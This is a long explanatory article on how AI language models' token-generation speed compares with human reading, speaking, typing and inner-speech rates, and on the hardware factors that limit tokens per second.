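# Estimating how fast AI systems think relative to humans

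## What is being compared when an AI is said to think faster

Estimates of AI thinking speed compare how quickly an AI system does mental work with how quickly a person does. These systems are nearly always large language models, programs such as Claude or ChatGPT that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A typical estimate divides the rate at which a model writes by the rate at which people read, speak or talk silently to themselves, and gives the result as a multiple of human speed, such as 5, 50 or 100 times. The main difficulty is knowing whether the two rates measure the same thing.

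Forecasters want the number to help predict how quickly AI systems could do research, including research on better AI, and whether people could keep up with what those systems were doing. Speed could also matter without any gain in intelligence. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades.

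### How a language model reads and writes

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of three-quarters of a word per token, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The ratio varies with the language and with how a particular model splits text. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned developers that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, the programmer Simon Willison noted an increase of about 30% over Sonnet 4.6. If both Sonnets wrote 100 tokens per second, the newer one would produce nearly a quarter fewer words per second.

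To produce a token, the model runs one forward pass. Numbers representing the text so far go through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights learned in training, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could follow. Software picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The layers have to run in order. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four matrix multiplications that must run one after another in each layer of a conventional model. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers, so by Erdil's count each token requires about 320 sequential steps.

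The model therefore writes one token at a time, since each pass needs the token that the previous pass produced. Exceptions include diffusion models, which can fill in many tokens together, but *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) sets these aside. When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens exist from the start, so it can process them in parallel through its layers. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode, and they time them separately.

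The gap between reading and writing speed is large. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* relays a measurement of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, working on a single request. The model began its answer 0.35 seconds after receiving a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, so it read more than 20,000 tokens per second. It then wrote at 216 tokens per second, about a hundredth of that speed. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, put typical human reading speed at 6 tokens per second. The model therefore read almost 4,000 times as fast as a person reads, and wrote 36 times as fast as a person reads, so the speed ratio for one model on one machine varies by a factor of about a hundred depending on whether its reading or its writing is measured.

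Most forecasters use the writing speed because a model that works through a problem before answering does so by writing intermediate text, its chain of thought, one token at a time like any other output. Users may never see this text. OpenAI, for example, bills reasoning tokens as output but leaves them out of the visible answer. Anyone who times a model by the words on the screen will miss part of what it wrote.

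Writing speed also leaves out the computation a model does while reading, which for some uses is most of the total. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate requests made to Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2024. In the coding traffic, the median prompt was 1,928 tokens long and the median output was 8 tokens.

### One copy, many copies and the clock

Three quantities go by the name of speed, and claims about fast AI often slide from one to another.

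Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy of a model produces in a single chain of thought. A copy is one running instance, working on its own stream of text. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a set of hardware produces across all the copies it runs. Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and end of a task, including any waiting.

There is a trade-off between serial speed and throughput. *VPP* (2026) explains that memory, rather than arithmetic, is the bottleneck during writing, because the chip spends much of each step fetching data. Once the chip has fetched the model's weights, it can apply them to many requests together. This batching raises the total output, but each user waits longer for each token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) compare this to choosing between a bus and a race car. In one configuration that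 SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

Two of the runs that Morph relays each show all three quantities. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The runs used different chips, so sharing does not explain the whole difference.

| | One request alone (B300 chips) | 64 requests sharing (B200 chips) |
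|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first token | 0.35 seconds | 4.25 seconds |
| Serial speed | 216 tokens per second | 40 tokens per second |
| Throughput while writing | 216 tokens per second | about 2,560 tokens per second |
| Wall-clock time for the answer | about 5 seconds | about 29 seconds |

The arrangement on the left is more than five times as fast when measured by serial speed or clock time, but the one on the right has twelve times the throughput.

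Commercial services can run much further towards the bus. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reposts figures that DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average, while each eight-chip server wrote about 14,800 tokens per second in total, which implies around 700 answers in progress on a server at any moment. Take the human reader at 6 tokens per second again. One copy ran at about 3.5 times that rate, and one server matched the combined rate of nearly 2,500 readers. Both statements are correct, but the 2,500 is a headcount. It says nothing about how soon any single line of reasoning would reach its end. (Estimates of how many AI "workers" a company could run start from throughput.)

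A model also doesn't have one fixed serial speed. According to the lecture notes in *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), companies including Anthropic and OpenAI sell a "fast mode" that delivers tokens about 2.5 times as quickly for 6 times the price. A claim that a model thinks 20 times as fast as a person is incomplete without the hardware, the setting, and the number of other users on the machine.

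Agrawal and colleagues divide the wall-clock time for a single question into time in the queue, time reading the prompt and time writing the answer. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps using other software, also waits for that software. SemiAnalysis are building a benchmark from real coding sessions that reproduces these delays. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes a minute, and spends four more minutes waiting for tests to run. Doubling its serial speed to 200 tokens per second would shorten the task only from five minutes to four and a half.

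### The formula behind the multiples

Every figure of the "so many times human speed" kind is a case of one formula:

speed ratio = (AI units per second × work done per AI unit) ÷ (human units per second × work done per human unit)

The units can be tokens, words, pages or anything else an analyst can count. "Work" means progress on a stated task. Most published figures include the two rates but omit the two work terms. Omitting them amounts to assuming they are equal, so that a token of machine text gets as much done as a token's worth of human thought.

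The usual calculation divides a model's writing speed, here 100 tokens per second, by the pace of human inner speech. For that pace, a figure of 380 words per minute has circulated among forecasters, which is 6.3 words per second. At three-quarters of a word per token, this comes to about 8.4 tokens per second, so the ratio is 100 ÷ 8.4, or about 12. Using a reader's 6 tokens per second instead raises the ratio to about 17. Keeping the 380 words per minute but switching to a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that makes 30% more tokens from the same words lowers it to about 9.

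These are modest shifts. The work terms can do far more damage, as becomes clear if the formula is turned round. The more work each token does, the fewer tokens the task needs. So, as long as writing takes up all of the model's time, the formula is equivalent to this:

speed ratio = (AI tokens per second ÷ human tokens per second) × (tokens the human needs ÷ tokens the AI needs)

Suppose the model from the example writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a puzzle that a person solves in ten seconds, while getting through about 84 tokens' worth of inner speech. The model needs twenty seconds, so it works at half the person's speed even though its raw token rate is 12 times as high. Now suppose the same model, on the same hardware, writes a 750-word summary (about 1,000 tokens) in ten seconds, and a person would need an hour to write one as good. The model is 360 times as fast on that task.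 In neither case does the ratio of raw rates match the ratio of completion times.

The swing looks tidy because the numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A rate in tokens per second depends on the model and its hardware, but the number of tokens needed depends on the task, the model's habits, such as wordiness, and the standard the result has to meet. For the person, there may be no token count, only a guess at how many words of inner speech would have filled the time.

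### Why the ratio is simpler for a brain emulation

People discussed minds running at multiples of human speed before today's language models existed, and much of that discussion was about a different kind of machine, the whole brain emulation. This is a hypothetical program that would reproduce the signals in a particular person's brain, based on a detailed scan. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls such a program an "em" and works out what an economy full of them might look like. Ems can run at many speeds. For example, a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one-thousandth of human speed.

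These multiples have a plain meaning for an em. The em and the original brain go through the same computation at different rates, so any unit of thought an analyst picks takes the same work for both, and the work terms in the formula cancel. A kilo-em would both do mental arithmetic and compose a sonnet 1,000 times as fast as the person it came from.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same idea "speed superintelligence" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *speed superintelligence* entry defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's passage in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since five hours at that speed equal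 between five and six years of thinking at human speed.

Even for an em, the ratio applies only to thinking speed. In Bostrom's example, the same 10,000-fold mind watches a dropped teacup take hours to reach the carpet, and an em waiting for the result of a laboratory experiment would find the wait similarly tedious. Hanson also estimates that kilo-ems would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because the signal delay over longer distances would feel too long.

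Ems would also make it easy to trade speed against numbers. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power and about the same memory. Hanson expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed across a factor of a million in either direction. Where computing is the main expense, the budget for one kilo-em could instead run about a thousand ems at human speed. For language models on present hardware, cost is not proportional to speed. SemiAnalysis found that a tenfold increase in speed for each user cut total output by a factor of about thirty.

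More fundamentally, a language model performs a different computation from a human brain, rather than the same one at a higher rate. No step in the model's computation corresponds to a known amount of human thought, so there is no reason for the work terms to cancel. An analyst has to choose what to count, such as words written, pages read or finished tasks of a given quality, and each choice gives its own ratio. If a model cannot do a task at all, there is no ratio for that task, however quickly it produces tokens. Words have been the popular choice because models and people both produce them, but they are much easier to count for a model than for a person thinking in silence.

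## Measured human rates of reading, speaking, writing and inner speech

Researchers have timed people reading, talking and typing for more than a century, so most of the human rates that a forecaster might compare with an AI's speed are well measured. Silent thought, the rate forecasters most want, is much harder to measure. Published figures range from about 19 words per minute for composing text at a keyboard to more than 4,000 for one way of counting inner speech. Using one of these figures instead of the other changes the estimated ratio of a given model's speed to a human's by a factor of about 200.

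### Reading

The best source on silent reading is Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis, *How many words do we read per minute?*, which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average and fiction at 260. Non-fiction is slower because its words are longer. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. At four tokens to three words, the non-fiction average is about 5.3 tokens per second, slightly below the 6 that Agrawal and colleagues give for a typical reader.

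Brysbaert included only studies in which at least ten healthy adults silently read connected text in their native language, for comprehension or for fun. He excluded proofreading and studying for facts. The participants were mostly university students in rich Western countries, who may read faster than other people. In one study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 words per minute and a community sample averaged 218.

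Many writers still use 300 words per minute for reading speed. A 2009 review by the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton, which forecasters have relied on, gives 250 to 350 for skilled readers. Brysbaert traced one much-cited version of the figure to a table of ten readers, apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Larger samples that Rayner helped test in the same period read at 190 to 265 words per minute. Correcting the human rate from 300 to 238 raises an AI-to-human speed ratio by only about a quarter.

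The reader's purpose can matter more. The reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed that people have five reading "gears", from 138 words per minute when memorising a text to 650 when scanning it for a particular word. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate gears, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Even so, people read a contract they have to remember more slowly than a novel.

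Reading speed is partly limited by the eyes, which move in jumps and take in text only while they are still. Brysbaert relays a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in which four pauses per second at about seven letters each give 1,680 letters per minute, or 280 words if a word and its space take up six letters. If eye movements fully explained reading speed, it would reveal little about how fast the mind works. Listening provides a check because it doesn't depend on eye movements.

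### Speaking and listening

Speech is slower than silent reading. Narrators record audiobooks at 140 to 180 words per minute. In a second meta-analysis by Brysbaert, of 77 studies with 5,965 participants, the average rate for reading aloud was 183 words per minute. Instructions also affect the rate. Canadian students read a set of standard passages at 203 words per minute when the experimenter stressed speed, and at 181 when asked to read normally.

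Listeners can follow speech that is faster than people usually talk. To measure how much faster, experimenters compress recordings and test what listeners understood. A 1969 review that Brysbaert cites concluded that comprehension declines slowly up to about 275 words per minute and more steeply after that. *A Lingering Question Addressed* directly compared people's reading rate with their most efficient listening rate and found the two "highly similar". This makes it more likely that the speed at which people can understand language limits both reading and listening.

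The limit still depends on the material. In one experiment, any compression of a recorded formal lecture reduced comprehension, but listeners could still recall strings of numbers and letters at nearly twice the normal speed. The evidence on connected prose supports a listening rate lower than the figure of about 400 words per minute that some forecasters get by multiplying the ordinary speaking rate by two or three.

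Reading and listening rates measure how fast people take in words, whereas forecasters usually measure how fast a model produces them. The ratio of the two shows whether a person could keep up with what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about which of them would finish a piece of work first.

### Typing and composing

Writing is the closest human counterpart to what a language model does, and the slowest of these activities. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal et al., 2018), about 168,000 volunteers copied sentences in an online test and averaged 52 words per minute. People who choose to take a typing test probably type faster than the general public. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses 120 words per minute for an advanced typist.

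In a study comparing keyboards with speech-recognition software, Karat and colleagues (1999) found that computer users typed about 33 words per minute when copying and 19 when composing. Composing was around two-fifths slower because the users had to decide what to say. A model that writes 100 tokens per second is about 237 times as fast as the composing rate, but that ratio includes the time people spend typing as well as thinking, and it assumes that the two texts are equally good.

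### Korba's experiment on inner speech

Forecasters take their figure of 380 words per minute for human thinking from an experiment by Richard Korba. Korba published it in 1990, but forecasters have cited it as a 2016 paper. The same experiment also yielded a rate of about 4,200 words per minute. The two rates differ because of how Korba counted words.

Participants solved short verbal problems in their heads while Korba recorded the faint activity of their speech muscles using electromyography. According to the review *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*, after each problem they reported the inner speech they had used, in the clipped form in which it had occurred to them. The number of words in this report was the elliptical word count. They then expanded the same material into a full statement of how they had reached the answer, which gave the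 extended word count. Dividing each count by the time the person took to solve the problem gives a rate.

An invented example shows how much the two word counts can differ. Suppose a participant is told that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara, and is asked who is shortest. The participant might report thinking only "Ann, Beth, Cara", which is 3 words. The full statement might be "Ann is taller than Beth, and Beth is taller than Cara, so Cara must be shorter than both of them, which makes Cara the shortest of the three and therefore the answer", which is 32 words. If the thought took half a second, the elliptical rate is 360 words per minute and the extended rate is 3,840. The extended rate is how fast the participant would have had to talk to spell out the whole argument in that half second, not the speed of anything they actually said, even silently.

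*The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) offers a plausible account of how inner speech can convey so much in so few words. It describes speech production as a sequence in which a person forms a message, finds words and grammar for it, and then plans and makes the movements of the mouth. Inner speech can stop at different points in this sequence. If it stops early, it is condensed and may lack most of its grammar and sound. If it continues as far as planning the movements, it is expanded, and the person experiences something like a voice speaking in sentences.

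The elliptical count has some physical support. According to Korba's abstract, which Curionic reposts in *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*, it correlated with the muscle activity, more strongly when people solved simple problems quickly. The extended count is further removed from the original thought, because participants asked for a full explanation can easily add reasons that occurred to them only while explaining, and every added word raises the rate. Both counts also depend on people remembering fleeting thoughts accurately, and the problems were short and verbal, unlike much of a researcher's or engineer's work.

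The measured rates are much lower for inner speech in full sentences. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were slightly faster. In an earlier thesis, *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Brock (2008) had people say a sentence silently, repeat it aloud and press a key at the start and end of each. The silent and spoken averages did not differ significantly, and some people were faster aloud. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, with correlations above 0.85 in all three experiments.

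A person who talks silently in full sentences probably does so at about 160 to 200 words per minute, roughly half of Korba's elliptical rate of 380. That rate applies to clipped inner speech during short puzzles, so using it as a general speed of thought is a large extrapolation.

Using 4,200 words per minute instead of 380 changes only the work term in the speed-ratio formula, not the person's speed. On Korba's counts, a word of shorthand stood for about eleven words of full explanation. A model that reasons in complete, explicit sentences at 100 tokens per second would then match the person's pace approximately. But models can also write in clipped notes, and for those the elliptical rate of 380 is the fairer comparison.

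### Thinking without words

People don't talk to themselves in their heads most of the time, at least according to the most careful studies. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) uses descriptive experience sampling, a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, and they note what was in their mind just before each beep. Interviewers later help them describe those moments without offering a list of categories. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals* reports that inner speaking occurred in about 26% of sampled moments on average, with individuals ranging from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

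Other methods give higher numbers. A 1987 study in which students rated their own thoughts at each beep found some interior monologue in 51% of samples. Hurlburt argues that questionnaires make people use language to describe their experience, which nudges them into thinking verbally and inflates the count.

Images, feelings and sensations make up much of the rest. Hurlburt also reports "unsymbolised thinking", in which a person has a definite thought but is not aware of any words or pictures that express it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that it exists. Other researchers, whom Grandchamp and colleagues cite, treat it as the most condensed form of inner speech. In their view, inner speech can be condensed beyond Korba's clipped phrases until no words remain, so its rate in words per minute would fall to zero while the person was still thinking.

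Some people report very little inner speech. In a study published in 2024, Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 such adults with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed. The two groups performed similarly when switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought people rely on silent verbal cues to do this. The samples are small, and people may misreport their inner lives. Even so, dividing an AI system's speed by a person's rate of inner speech would imply that the first group barely thinks at all, which their test results contradict.

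### Bits per second

Information theory measures information in bits, a unit that doesn't depend on words. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, use bits to compare many kinds of human activity and conclude that people operate at about 10 bits per second.

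The main example is typing. An advanced typist produces two words per second, at five characters per word. Written English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, a figure that dates back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers study the cube before they start turning it, so the time they spend looking can be measured separately from the time they spend moving. Identifying one arrangement of the cube among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, and a record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of about 12 bits per second.

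The estimates agree less closely than the headline number suggests. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 10 for professional play of the video game StarCraft, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. This tenfold spread matters a great deal when deciding whether an AI is 5 or 50 times as fast as a person, though it hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's own question of why behaviour uses so little of the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

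Some of the spread comes from the method, which could change the estimate for the same recording threefold. Coupé and colleagues (2019) multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable and estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second. The totals are similar across languages because those with less information per syllable tend to be spoken faster. Zheng and Meister get only 13 bits per second for English narration at 160 words per minute. Coupé and colleagues judged how predictable a syllable was from the syllable before it, while Shannon's estimate, which Zheng and Meister use, draws on much more of the preceding text. The extra context makes each new piece of text more predictable, so it carries fewer bits.

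Critics have mostly questioned what the 10 bits leave out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was close to airtight for conscious tasks but ignored the unconscious control involved in standing and walking. Counting such processes could reveal much higher rates, according to the university's summary of the interview (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure includes only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so hitting a different key counts but hitting the same key harder doesn't.

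A more basic problem with using bits to time thought is that they measure how far a person has narrowed down the possible outcomes, not the work needed to choose well among them. A chess player who spends ten minutes picking one of 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A beginner who picks a move at random after one second has a rate 600 times as high.

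Converting to bits doesn't improve the comparison with a language model either, because the conversion is the same on both sides and cancels out. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 75 words per second, which is 37.5 times the typist's two. At one bit per character, the rates become 375 and 10 bits per second, and the ratio is still 37.5. It changes only if the analyst uses different estimates of predictability for the model and the person, and then the change is an artefact of that choice.

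### One model against each human rate

The table below compares different human rates with a model generating 100 tokens per second, or 4,500 words per minute at four tokens to three words. The silent-reading rows are relevant to whether staff could read everything a model writes as it appears. The composing row is a better guide to how soon a person and a model could each finish a first draft. The last two rows are candidates for comparing silent reasoning, and choosing between them requires deciding how many written words a moment of human thought is equivalent to.

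| Human activity | Source | Words per minute | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing at a keyboard | Karat and colleagues | 19 | 237 |
| Typing, average volunteer | Dhakal and colleagues | 52 | 87 |
| Typing, advanced | Zheng and Meister | 120 | 38 |
| Narrating a presentation | Zheng and Meister | 160 | 28 |
| Reading aloud | Brysbaert | 183 | 25 |
| Reading non-fiction silently | Brysbaert | 238 | 19 |
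| Reading fiction silently | Brysbaert | 260 | 17 |
| Following compressed speech | Brysbaert | 275 | 16 |
| Inner speech, elliptic | Korba | 380 | 12 |
| Inner speech, extended | Korba | about 4,200 | 1 |

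## How fast hardware lets a model produce tokens

Before language models existed, people estimated how fast machines would think by comparing chips with neurons, and their estimates were far higher than measured token speeds imply. A processor's clock ticks about a billion times per second (1 GHz), while a neuron typically fires between 1 and 100 times per second. Dividing a billion by 100 gives a ratio of ten million. This ratio is too high because a chip needs millions of ticks to produce one token.

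### The clock-speed argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a more cautious version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for each neural spike, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement on the book's website, explains this allowance by supposing that a few hundred transistors hold a neuron's state and must change 1,000 times in a row whenever the neuron spikes. Transistors that switch a billion times per second could then process a million spikes per second, while a fast neuron spikes 100 times per second. The supplement presents this as what physics permits, not as a forecast for any existing system.

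Only operations that have to happen one after another count against the 10,000. If a neuron turned out to do a million things at once, a faithful copy would need more transistors but no more time. But such a copy would need separate circuitry for every neuron. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models have a limited set of arithmetic units, which they use on one piece of the network after another.

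### Erdil's 20 milliseconds per token

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) worked out how long a GPU takes to do something useful, using Nvidia's A100 running at 1.41 GHz as the example. The table gives Erdil's figures, converted between time and clock cycles at that speed.

| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
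| Access to the nearest cache | about 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Access to the next cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Matrix multiplication that uses the chip well | 100 microseconds | about 141,000 |
| One token | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

A chip must fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and software takes time to start each operation. These delays add up to about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small. Keeping the arithmetic units busy requires larger matrices, which take at least about 100 microseconds to multiply.

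Erdil then assumed a model with 100 layers and two serial multiplications in each. A conventional model has four per layer, but designers can halve that by running the layer's two main parts side by side. Each token then takes 200 multiplications at 100 microseconds each, or 20 milliseconds, in which time a neuron firing 100 times per second would fire twice. At that speed the model can write 50 tokens per second in one stream, and the chip can serve many other requests at the same time.

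The 100 microseconds is a limit on economical use, though, and not on what the chip can do. An operator who split each matrix over enough chips, and let them sit idle most of the time, could approach 4.5 microseconds per multiplication. On Erdil's own figures that would give 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second. (Erdil also doubted that token speed measures thinking speed at all, since weaker models often produce tokens faster.)

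### The case for much faster hardware

Max H, one of the readers who challenged Erdil in the comments, argued that neither a neuron's firing period nor a chip's clock cycle is a unit of useful thought. The brain also needs many firings to get anything done, so Max H thought it unfair to discount only the chip's clock cycles. Erdil answered that this was a reason to drop the comparison altogether. Neither estimated how many firings a useful step takes, and without that estimate the raw ratio can't be corrected in either direction.

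Max H also argued from power density. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the working part is a millimetre thick. The brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Below about 5 GHz, engineers can usually raise clock speed by using more power, so a computation that the brain performs at such a low power density should be able to run far faster in silicon. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only once somebody knows how to run the brain's computation, or an equally good one, on a chip, and it doesn't give a speed for any existing model.

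An engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed giving each of a model's weights its own multiplier, much as every connection in the brain has its own physical hardware. The engineer counted the equivalent of about 564,000 multipliers on an H100, the A100's successor, so a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Layer for layer, it would then run one to two million times as fast as the brain, which runs at roughly 1 kHz.

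Someone replied that the speed of light would limit the clock speed. A single chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and signals crossing it would limit a shared clock to around 300 kHz. The engineer answered that thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock, could be connected by optical links. Signals would still take time to travel between layers, which would delay each token. The engineer also conceded that nobody was likely to build such a machine, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same silicon.

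Another commenter noted that multiplying two matrices of size N takes about log N steps in sequence if enough circuits work in parallel. For N = 16,384, that means one multiplication step and 14 rounds of addition. If each step took ten ticks at 1 GHz, the 200 matrix multiplications for one token would take 30 microseconds, or about 33,000 tokens per second. This estimate leaves out the time needed to move data, which accounts for most of the time lost on real chips.

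*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the writer Gwern, lists ten hardware and software changes that could shorten a programming task that a Cerebras system completed in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens per second. The hardware changes include higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, chips with one model's weights wired in permanently, and optical hardware. Gwern guesses that all ten together might bring the task down to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold gain. But several of the changes don't make the same pass run faster. Some reduce the number of tokens, by using a programming language designed for terse machine output or by compressing the chain of thought. Others shrink the model, which Gwern expects to lower quality somewhat, and he suggests running ten copies and keeping the best answer to compensate. The 150-fold figure is therefore a guess about the time to finish a task, and today's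 token speeds shouldn't be multiplied by it.

### What sets the time for one token

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt separates the causes of delay with a small example, a network of 16 layers that each hold a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill half a gigabyte. To process one token, an A100 GPU has to read all of them from memory, which takes 330 microseconds. The arithmetic takes only 1.6 microseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

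If 256 requests share one read, reading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400. Each user waits about a fifth longer than with a single request, but the chip does 256 times as much work.

Beyond a certain batch size, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and every further request slows the others down. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates a threshold of 295 tokens, regardless of the model, for hardware that performs 3.96 million billion operations per second and reads 6.7 terabytes per second.

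Memory speed also explains why many developers have adopted designs that use only part of the model for each token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, the August 2026 version has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion per token. At one byte per weight, memory running at 6.7 terabytes per second could deliver those 49 billion weights in 7.3 milliseconds, which allows at most 137 tokens per second. Delivering all 1.6 trillion would take 239 milliseconds and allow only about four tokens per second.

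Operators can produce tokens faster by spreading the weights over more chips, because each chip then reads a smaller share. When Steinhardt splits one of the example's layers over four A100s, the time for that layer falls from 25 microseconds to about 6. A wider model therefore needn't be slower if the operator has enough chips. Extra layers do add delay, however many chips the operator has, because layers have to run in order.

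Splitting the work also requires chips to exchange results. Steinhardt puts the fixed delay from memory and network at one to two microseconds per multiplication. Steinhardt's example, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, needs 160 multiplications in a row. At 1.5 microseconds each, the delay comes to 0.24 milliseconds per token, which would cap the speed at about 4,200 tokens per second even if reading and arithmetic took no time.

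Steinhardt estimates that each matrix multiplication takes four to five microseconds in total on a large A100 cluster, and that a full pass takes 0.7 milliseconds. That is about 1,400 tokens per second, nearly 30 times Erdil's figure for the same chip. Steinhardt assumes that the operator divides each matrix among 512 to 2,048 GPUs, so each GPU's share of the arithmetic would take only about a microsecond at full efficiency. If every multiplication also has the 4.5 microseconds of overhead in Erdil's post, the chips would spend only about a fifth of the time on arithmetic. Erdil's estimate looks closer to the speed an operator could afford on ordinary GPUs, and Steinhardt's looks closer to what good engineering might achieve.

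### Getting more tokens from each pass, or faster passes

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while a chip reads weights. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass, just as it would read a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The same pass supplies the correct token at that point. Suppose a pass takes 20 milliseconds, drafting takes 4, and the large model accepts two drafted tokens on average. The system then produces an average of three tokens every 24 milliseconds, so the speed rises from 50 to 125 tokens per second. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict or when a large batch already uses the spare capacity. DeepSeek offers V4 Pro with an optional module of this kind, which adds about 100 billion weights.

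Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or scrambled positions and revise many of them in each pass, rather than producing one token after another. The time they take therefore depends more on the number of passes than on the length of the text. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) reports measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. In June 2026, Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the start-up Inception, led the list at 1,075 tokens per second, followed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 358.

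Other companies, such as Cerebras and Groq, reduce the memory bottleneck by keeping weights in on-chip memory. Cerebras makes its processor from an entire silicon wafer, with memory beside the arithmetic units. Both companies' chips can read weights much faster than a GPU can from separate memory chips, so they don't need a large batch to make each read worthwhile. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon per byte, so a large model has to be spread over many chips or wafers.

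### Speeds measured in 2026

The leading models write at 50 to 80 tokens per second in their standard modes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that Anthropic model at 55 to 69 tokens per second, depending on how much effort the user asks for. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists the DeepSeek model at 78.1, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8.

A model's measured speed can depend as much on the method of measurement as on the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* page lists 71 tokens per second for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship at its highest effort, while a different version of the page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 45. A change in the definition of speed probably explains most of the difference. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines speed as output tokens divided by the total time of the request, including the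 wait for the first token.

Fast modes increase speed moderately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page shows a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic for OpenAI's fast mode, also at twice the standard price.

Specialised hardware makes a much larger difference. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras systems at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. According to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the extra speed does not reduce quality, and only selected customers had access at first. Smaller models run faster still. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras' newest system, and up to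 3,431 for Google's Gemma 4 31B on Groq's.

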